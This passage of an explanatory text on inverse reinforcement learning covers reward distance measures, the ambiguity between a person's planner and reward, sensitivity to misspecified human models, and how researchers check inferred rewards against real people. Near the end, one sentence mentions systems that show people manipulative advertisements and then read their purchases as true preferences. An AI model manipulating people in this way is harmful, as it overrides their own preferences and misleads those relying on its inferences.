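Correlation ignores scale, so doubling a reward makes no difference.

For example, with the four moves weighted equally, a reward of 1 for staying in B has distance 0 from any shaped or rescaled copy of itself. Its distance is 0.24 from a reward of 1 for every move that ends in B, and 0.88 from a reward of 1 for staying in A.

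EPIC can detect differences between rewards that don't show up in behaviour in one environment. Gleave and colleagues constructed two gridworld rewards that have the same optimal policy when every step succeeds, but an EPIC distance of 0.27. If the agent can slip, only one of the rewards makes a detour away from a cliff worthwhile.

They also measured rewards that adversarial IRL had learned in a maze. The policies trained alongside these rewards scored −5.4 and −5.1, about as good as the −5.2 from training on the true reward. But the learned rewards were at distances of 0.57 and 0.78 from the true reward, and new policies trained on them in the same maze scored −27 and −31. Rewards learned from preference comparisons were at a distance of 0.07, and a new policy trained on them scored −5.6.

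If two rewards are at distance zero, they have the same optimal policies under any dynamics, but this is guaranteed only at the discount used in the formula. At a discount of 0.5, an agent with the shaped reward in the two-state world behaves very differently from one with no preferences.

For distances above zero, Gleave and colleagues prove an upper bound on the return lost by optimising the wrong reward, but the bound is extremely loose. On a 100-state grid with four actions, a discount of 0.9 and equal weight on every conceivable move, the distance might have to be below about three millionths for the bound to be useful with rewards of size 1.

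The measured distance between two rewards also depends on which moves are used to compare them. Gleave and colleagues built a reward that matched the true one everywhere except at a remote spot in the maze, where it was higher than at the real goal. Measured on the moves of a random walker, which rarely reached that spot, the distance between the two rewards was only 0.02, yet a policy trained on the altered reward scored −30. When they added an expert's moves to cover more of the maze, the distance rose to 0.40.

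## Does an inferred reward show what the demonstrator intends?

An inferred reward does not, by itself, show what the demonstrator intends. Behaviour depends on both what the demonstrator wants and how they choose actions to get it, and demonstrations alone cannot separate the two. To read the reward as an intention, we have to assume something about how the demonstrator chooses actions, and a wrong assumption can make the inferred reward badly wrong.

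Skalse and Abate point out in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) that this matters less when an algorithm only has to copy an expert than when it has to find out what she wants.

### A reward and a way of planning

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe a person by a pair $(p, R)$, where $R$ is her reward function and $p$ is her planner, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all her skill and biases. A pair fits her behaviour if $p(R)$ is the policy we observe.

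They assume that we already know her policy in every state, so further recordings would tell us nothing new. Suppose she always walks to the gold in the five-cell corridor. At least four pairs fit:

| Planner | Reward | What a robot serving her should do |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the best route | 1 for reaching the gold | Bring her gold |
| Picks the worst route | −1 for reaching the gold | Keep gold away from her |
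| Steps right whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Anything |
| Picks the best immediate reward and ignores the future | 1 for each step right | Keep her moving right |

The planner that picks the worst route is the mirror image of the one that picks the best. Every planner $p$ has a mirror image $-p$, which treats each reward as its opposite:

$$(-p)(R) = p(-R), \qquad \text{so} \qquad (-p)(-R) = p(R)$$

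The two minus signs cancel for every reward function in every environment, so both explanations would predict the same steps even if we moved the gold, changed the discount or recorded her for years. Recordings under varied conditions reduce the ambiguity described in the previous section, but they do not reduce this one.

A robot that has no information about her planner cannot rule out large losses either. Suppose it has to choose between gold and silver for her, and the value of each to her could be anything from −1 to 1. If it always takes the gold, it could lose 2 compared with the better choice. If it tosses a coin, it could still lose 1 on average, and no other policy has a smaller worst-case loss. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem that extends this to other environments. For any policy, some reward function makes the loss at least half of the largest possible.

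### Why simplicity does not settle it

It is tempting to reply that a person who plans perfectly to get the opposite of what she wants is an absurdly complicated theory. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it isn't. They measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that produces it, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. Their argument has three steps:

1. Running the planner on the reward gives the policy. A program for any fitting pair therefore needs only a short addition to produce the policy, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy.
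2. A program for the policy needs only a short addition to produce a useless pair, such as "do this whatever the reward" with a reward of zero. Useless pairs are therefore among the simplest that fit.
3. A program for the true pair needs only two minus signs to produce its mirror image.

They also conjecture that any planner-reward pair we would accept as reasonable is more complex than the useless ones. This is a conjecture because nobody has formally defined "reasonable". Their main reason is that a reasonable pair has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation. For example, irrelevant numbers seem to affect the price people will pay for chocolate more than the price they will pay for wine. People also disagree about what counts as rational, and sometimes change their own minds, so dividing behaviour into a planner and a reward involves choices that the behaviour does not determine.

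The conjecture is plausible, but the mirror image is a problem even without it. How serious it is depends on what counts as a small difference in length. A standard simplicity prior halves the probability for each extra bit, so if the two minus signs take ten bits, the ordinary pair is about a thousand times as probable as its mirror image. But a programming language with a built-in command for minimising could make the mirror image more probable instead, so a difference of a few bits in one language is weak evidence of what somebody wants. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their result depends on the language and fails in some contrived ones.

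*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post by one of the paper's authors, compares this problem to having two physical theories that make identical predictions. No data can change the theories' relative probability, but either one works for making predictions. The choice between rewards does matter, because a robot that acted on the mirror-image reward would try to keep the gold-seeker from the gold.

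### Assumptions and evidence that can help

The usual solution is to assume that people are reasonably good at getting what they want. The Boltzmann formula already contains this assumption, which rules out the mirror-image explanation that people want the opposite and are systematically bad at getting it. Armstrong and Mindermann don't object to the assumption, but argue that it has to come from somewhere other than the recordings. They call such assumptions normative, and argue that people must share some of them because we often agree about what others want and when they are being irrational.

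Calling a demonstrator "reasonably good" leaves open what kinds of mistakes they make. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. Under a Boltzmann model, one missed deadline can be a random mistake, but if she misses every deadline, the inferred reward has to imply that she doesn't mind being late.

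Psychologists have another explanation, the planning fallacy, which is people's tendency to underestimate how long their work will take. An algorithm that allows for this can infer that she wanted to finish on time. But a wrong assumption about her psychology can also lead to a wrong inference. If the algorithm instead assumes that she overvalues immediate rewards, it may infer that she enjoys writing late at night.

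Evidence from outside a demonstrator's behaviour can help show what she intends, because the same action can be rational under two opposite rewards. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob, who has been betting confidently. She has a very strong hand and decides to call, which ends the game. If she wants money, she calls because her cards will probably win. If she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win, she calls because his confidence suggests that his hand is even better.

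If we could read the procedure in her head, we could see whether she estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. But we would have to know what each part of the procedure represents, which is much harder in a brain than in a program with labelled variables. We could also watch how she plays when she knows Bob's cards. That would distinguish the two explanations if we still assume she is trying to get what she wants.

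### How much do small errors matter?

Suppose we accept that people are roughly rational, and our model of them is only slightly wrong. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask which errors still let us infer a reward with the right optimal policies, given unlimited data:

- If we assume a perfect expert, no error is safe.
- If we assume a Boltzmann-rational expert, we can be wrong about her exact probabilities, as long as she takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. A gold-seeker who turns the right way 70% of the time, whatever the stakes, causes no problem.
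- Under any of the standard models, the discount and the dynamics have to be exactly right.

A stricter test is whether the inferred reward ranks all policies correctly, including mediocre ones. Under this test, the Boltzmann and soft planning models are robust only to errors in the assumed amount of noise.

In these results, a reward is either right or wrong, so they can't show whether a small error does only a little damage. Skalse and Abate (2024) therefore measure the damage with the STARC distance. It is 0 if two rewards rank all policies the same way, 1 if they rank them in opposite ways, and about 0.5 if they are unrelated. Unlike the EPIC distance, it ignores how a reward is divided among an action's random outcomes. Skalse and Abate prove that if our discount is wrong by any amount, we can't guarantee a distance below 0.5.

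For example, suppose a walker can go straight home for a reward of 0 or take a two-step detour that gives her 0.5 for the first step and nothing for the second. She takes the detour. Her discount factor is 0.89, but we assume it is 0.9. A reward of −89.5 for the first step and 100 for the second would also explain her choice, because at our discount factor the detour is worth −89.5 + 0.9 × 100 = 0.5. At her real discount factor it is worth −89.5 + 0.89 × 100 = −0.5, so a robot that uses this reward with her real discount factor takes her straight home.

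Mistakes about the dynamics cause the same problem, including when the expert makes them. Skalse and Abate use a grid where the floor may be slippery, in which case a step to the right goes right, up-right or down-right with equal probability. Suppose someone who believes the floor is slippery gets 2 for either diagonal move to the right, −1 for moving straight right, and the opposite amounts for moves to the left. She expects a step to the right to be worth 1 on average, so she goes right. If we assume that she expects a dry floor, we infer that she likes going right. But once she learns that the floor is dry, she goes left, because moving straight left is worth 1 and moving straight right is worth −1.

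Skalse and Abate also prove that tiny changes in the observed policy can reverse the inferred preference. At a fork with $c = 1$, someone who values gold 0.01 more than silver takes the gold 50.25% of the time, while someone who values silver 0.01 more takes it 49.75% of the time. A habit that shifts a person's choices by half a percentage point can therefore make us infer the opposite preference. Ruling out small reward functions doesn't solve this, because a large one can consist almost entirely of potential shaping.

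These are all worst cases. The false reward for the detour involves numbers about 200 times larger than the stakes it has to explain, and a sensible prior would make it very improbable. The reversed preference at the fork reduces the person's reward by only 0.01 each time, if her preference is that weak. If she has a strong preference but chooses carelessly, the data look the same, but the mistake reduces her reward by more.

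Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove a worst-case result and a milder one in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. In an example similar to their worst case, actions are numbers between 0 and 1, and we have recorded one. The person behaves as our model predicts, except that she is a billion times more likely than predicted to choose a number in a tiny interval around the recorded one. If the interval is a trillionth wide, she chooses from it only about 0.1% of the time, so our model is nearly right. Yet the squared error in the inferred reward parameters can exceed half of its largest possible value. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because the person has to depart from the model right around the recorded action.

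The milder result is a bound on the average error:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \tilde\theta - \theta^* \rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{\kappa}\; \mathbb{E}_s\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi^*(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot \mid s)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\theta^*$ denotes the true reward parameters and $\tilde\theta$ the inferred ones. The person's policy is $\pi^*$, and $\tilde\pi$ is the policy our model predicts for the true reward. Halving the model's error halves the bound.

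The constant $\kappa$ comes from a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if raising the reward for chocolate makes someone less likely to choose vanilla, raising it further must not make her more likely to choose vanilla. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem where this condition fails. They also assume that only one set of parameters fits the data best, which Skalse and Abate say is usually false.

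The bound can also be loose. For discounts of 0.89 and 0.9, four actions and rewards of size 1, Hong and colleagues' formula gives an upper bound of about 7.3 on the model's error. If the person always picks the same action, a model that guesses at random among the four has an error of only 1.4.

Hong and colleagues simulated people in gridworlds and a spacecraft landing game who misjudged the dynamics, cared too little about the future or were still learning. The error in the inferred reward grew gradually with the error in the model of the person. The researchers then recorded ten people playing the landing game and trained a policy to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers moved their model in steps from a near-optimal pilot towards the policy trained on the players, they inferred the position of the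 landing pad more and more accurately.

This is encouraging, but each experiment had only one unknown number, and in practice nobody knows the human policy in advance, so nobody can adjust a model towards it. The theory and the experiments are compatible, because errors can grow much more when a reward has a free parameter for every move than when it has a few well-chosen ones.

Large errors in the model of the demonstrator are a more practical concern. In *Human irrationality* (2021), Chan, Critch and Dragan find that wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality greatly harms inference, both in random decision problems and in a driving simulation. In many cases, assuming the right type of bias made inference much better, even when the assumed strength was wrong. When the person was short-sighted, assuming the wrong kind of short-sightedness still worked better than assuming Boltzmann rationality.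 It can therefore be well worth including a rough account of human psychology in the model.

### Can several tasks reveal a bias?

If someone has the same bias in every task, we can look for it in tasks where we know the reward. Suppose we pay her 1 for gold and 0.5 for silver, and she chooses the silver when she is in cell 2 of the corridor. At a discount of $\gamma$, the gold is worth $\gamma^2$ to her from there, so $\gamma$ must be below about 0.71.

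Later she takes silver from cell 2 in a task where we don't know her reward. If we assumed the usual discount factor of 0.9, we would infer that silver is worth at least 0.81 times as much to her as gold. We now know that silver worth even half as much as gold would be enough to explain her choice. This reasoning assumes that she cares only about the payment in the first task, and that she is equally impatient in both tasks.

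Shah, Gundotra and colleagues tried to learn biases without specifying them in advance. Their simulated people moved around grids containing good and bad places. Some planned only a few steps ahead, some misjudged the chance of a step going astray, and some gave in to nearby temptations. A neural network stood in for the planner. It took a map and a reward function as inputs and produced a policy, using layers that imitate repeated Bellman updates. They tried two approaches:

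1. **Some rewards known:** train the network on the tasks with known rewards. Then keep it fixed and adjust the rewards of the other tasks until its policies match the behaviour.
2. **No rewards known:** push the network towards near-optimal planning, and fit it and the rewards together.

Both approaches need more than the assumption that the demonstrator has the same bias in every task. Someone who always gets the opposite of what she wants also has the same bias in every task, so adding tasks can't rule out the possibility that her true rewards are the opposite of the inferred ones. The first approach rules this out using the known rewards, and the second by assuming that people plan nearly optimally.

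In experiments, learning the planner could give better inferred rewards than making a wrong assumption about the person. But the neural network could only plan approximately, which reduced accuracy more than learning the bias improved it. An exact planner with a slightly wrong model of the person did better, even when the network had access to some of the true rewards. Better neural planners might remove this disadvantage, but researchers would still need the extra assumptions.

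Shah and colleagues also call it a strong assumption that the bias is shared across tasks, because people may use different rules of thumb for different tasks. A commuter may judge driving times well after years of practice but misjudge train times.

Adding more demonstrators doesn't help if they all have the same bias. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf describe their experts as having "different preferences and biases", but their reward-policy model gives each task only a reward and a noise level, so any other bias has to appear in the reward. If a whole town wrongly believes that a bridge is closed, a hierarchical model will infer that the residents dislike the bridge, and data from each new resident will strengthen that inference. A well-calibrated posterior doesn't prevent this error, because methods such as the one by Bajgar and colleagues assume that the expert is Boltzmann-rational.

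### What a difference between two rewards can mean

Suppose a short path runs along a lava pool. The time it saves is worth a reward of 0.2, and slipping into the lava gives a reward of −1. Ann slips 10% of the time, so the path is worth 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 to her and she takes it. Ben slips 30% of the time, so it is worth 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1 to him and he goes the long way round.

An algorithm that assumes everyone slips 10% of the time can explain Ben's choice only by giving lava a penalty of more than 2 for him. It will infer that Ben minds lava much more than Ann does, although they mind it equally and differ only in skill. A robot that slips 10% of the time and uses this inferred reward to carry Ben would also go the long way round, although the short path would be better for him.

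The same happens if Ben is as steady as Ann but believes he slips 30% of the time. Habit can also look like a preference. If Ben has walked the long way since childhood and never tried the path, his recordings are again the same.

Joint inference can also wrongly label places as forbidden because no demonstrator visited them. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, simulated walkers on a 6 × 6 grid, some of whom preferred grass and others rock. None could enter the water. From 20 unlabelled walks, the algorithm inferred the walkers' preferences and a set of forbidden cells. It correctly marked the water, but it also marked several ordinary cells that the walkers hadn't visited only because they had no reason to.

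Groups inferred from demonstrations also may not reflect different intentions. Suppose some commuters drive and others take the train, and all of them want the fastest journey but rely on navigation apps that give different travel times. An algorithm that assumes they all know the true travel times will probably sort them into people who like cars and people who like trains. These groups would reflect real differences in behaviour and predict tomorrow's journeys well, even though the commuters' values are the same.

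A group's average reward can also fail to match any member's reward, as the pooled reward did for the gold-seeker and the silver-seeker. If half of a group cares only about speed and the other half only about quiet, a fairly fast, fairly quiet train might look ideal under the average reward but disappoint everyone in the group.

Inference becomes even harder if the system can influence the people it observes. Armstrong and Mindermann mention systems that show people manipulative advertisements and then infer from their purchases that they really like the products. The same purchases could come from someone who wants the product or from someone whose usual preferences were overridden by the advertisement.

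### What researchers can check with real people

Real people don't come with a known true reward, so researchers check other things.

*Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments*, a 2026 dissertation, includes a study of students using a computer tutor for probability. The students could decide how to work on a problem, for example by solving it or studying a worked solution. The study used 53 demonstrations, selected for high learning gains. An expectation-maximisation method grouped them by inferred reward and learned a policy for each group. The method predicted students' decisions better than the other imitation methods and two reinforcement learning policies.

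This is good evidence that the students differed in consistent ways, but we can't infer why from it. Students who choose worked solutions may want to save effort, or they may doubt that they can solve the problem. Held-out prediction also can't distinguish an agent that maximizes a reward from one that minimizes the negative of that reward, since both make the same predictions.

Another method in the dissertation lets the reward change during a recording. It predicted decisions better than fixed-reward methods for students and in three sets of hospital records. But a student who gradually learns which way of studying works will also change her behaviour, even if she wants the same thing throughout.

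A reward that predicts doctors' decisions well may reflect hospital rules or a shortage of beds as well as the doctors' view of what is good for patients.

The dissertation also reports a classroom trial of a policy learned from student demonstrations, though not of the version that groups students. Students made their own choices, and the policy overrode them only when their choice differed from its own. They scored significantly higher on tests than students who received the same types of exercise without adaptive guidance. Adjusted for starting level, their scores were also higher than those of students taught with a reinforcement learning policy, which was trained on far more data and overrode students more than twice as often.

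A trial like this is a stronger test than prediction because it shows that the policy does some good. But the trial measured that good by a test score, and a student who mainly wants to finish early may learn more under this policy without finishing any earlier.

Researchers can check the rewards a method infers from real people by giving those people a goal first. In Hong and colleagues' landing game, players had to land on a pad, so the researchers knew where the players were trying to go and could measure the error. Such a test can expose a bad model of human planning before anyone uses it on people with unknown goals, but it can't guarantee that people plan the same way when they choose their own goals.

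### Using an inferred reward without overreading it

An inferred reward can predict behaviour well even if it is wrong about the reasons, as long as the real reasons stay the same. The reward that exaggerates Ben's fear of lava correctly predicts that he will avoid the path tomorrow. But if a guide takes his arm, so that he slips only 10% of the time, he will take the path, and the same reward will wrongly predict that he avoids it. Before using inferred rewards to plan for a train closure, it would therefore be sensible to test them on recordings from an earlier closure, not just from ordinary days.

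Inferred rewards can also support comparisons if both estimates have the same error. Suppose we estimate Ben's dislike of lava from his choices on many paths with different time savings. Our estimate will be three times too high, because he slips three times as often as we assume. If the estimate doubles a year later and his balance has not changed, his dislike has doubled. A comparison between Ben and Ann is less reliable, because the error affects only Ben's estimate.

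An inferred reward can also help us decide what to ask the demonstrator. If the algorithm infers that Ben has an unusually strong aversion to lava, we can ask him how bad a fall would be and how often he expects to slip. If he says he expects to slip 30% of the time, we can correct the inferred reward.

Ben's answers are evidence about his preferences, but they can also be wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which the order of the questions changed how people assessed their own values. We can test Ben's explanation by offering him a guide whose arm he can hold. If he then takes the path, he was probably worried about slipping. If he still refuses, he may mind the lava more than he said.
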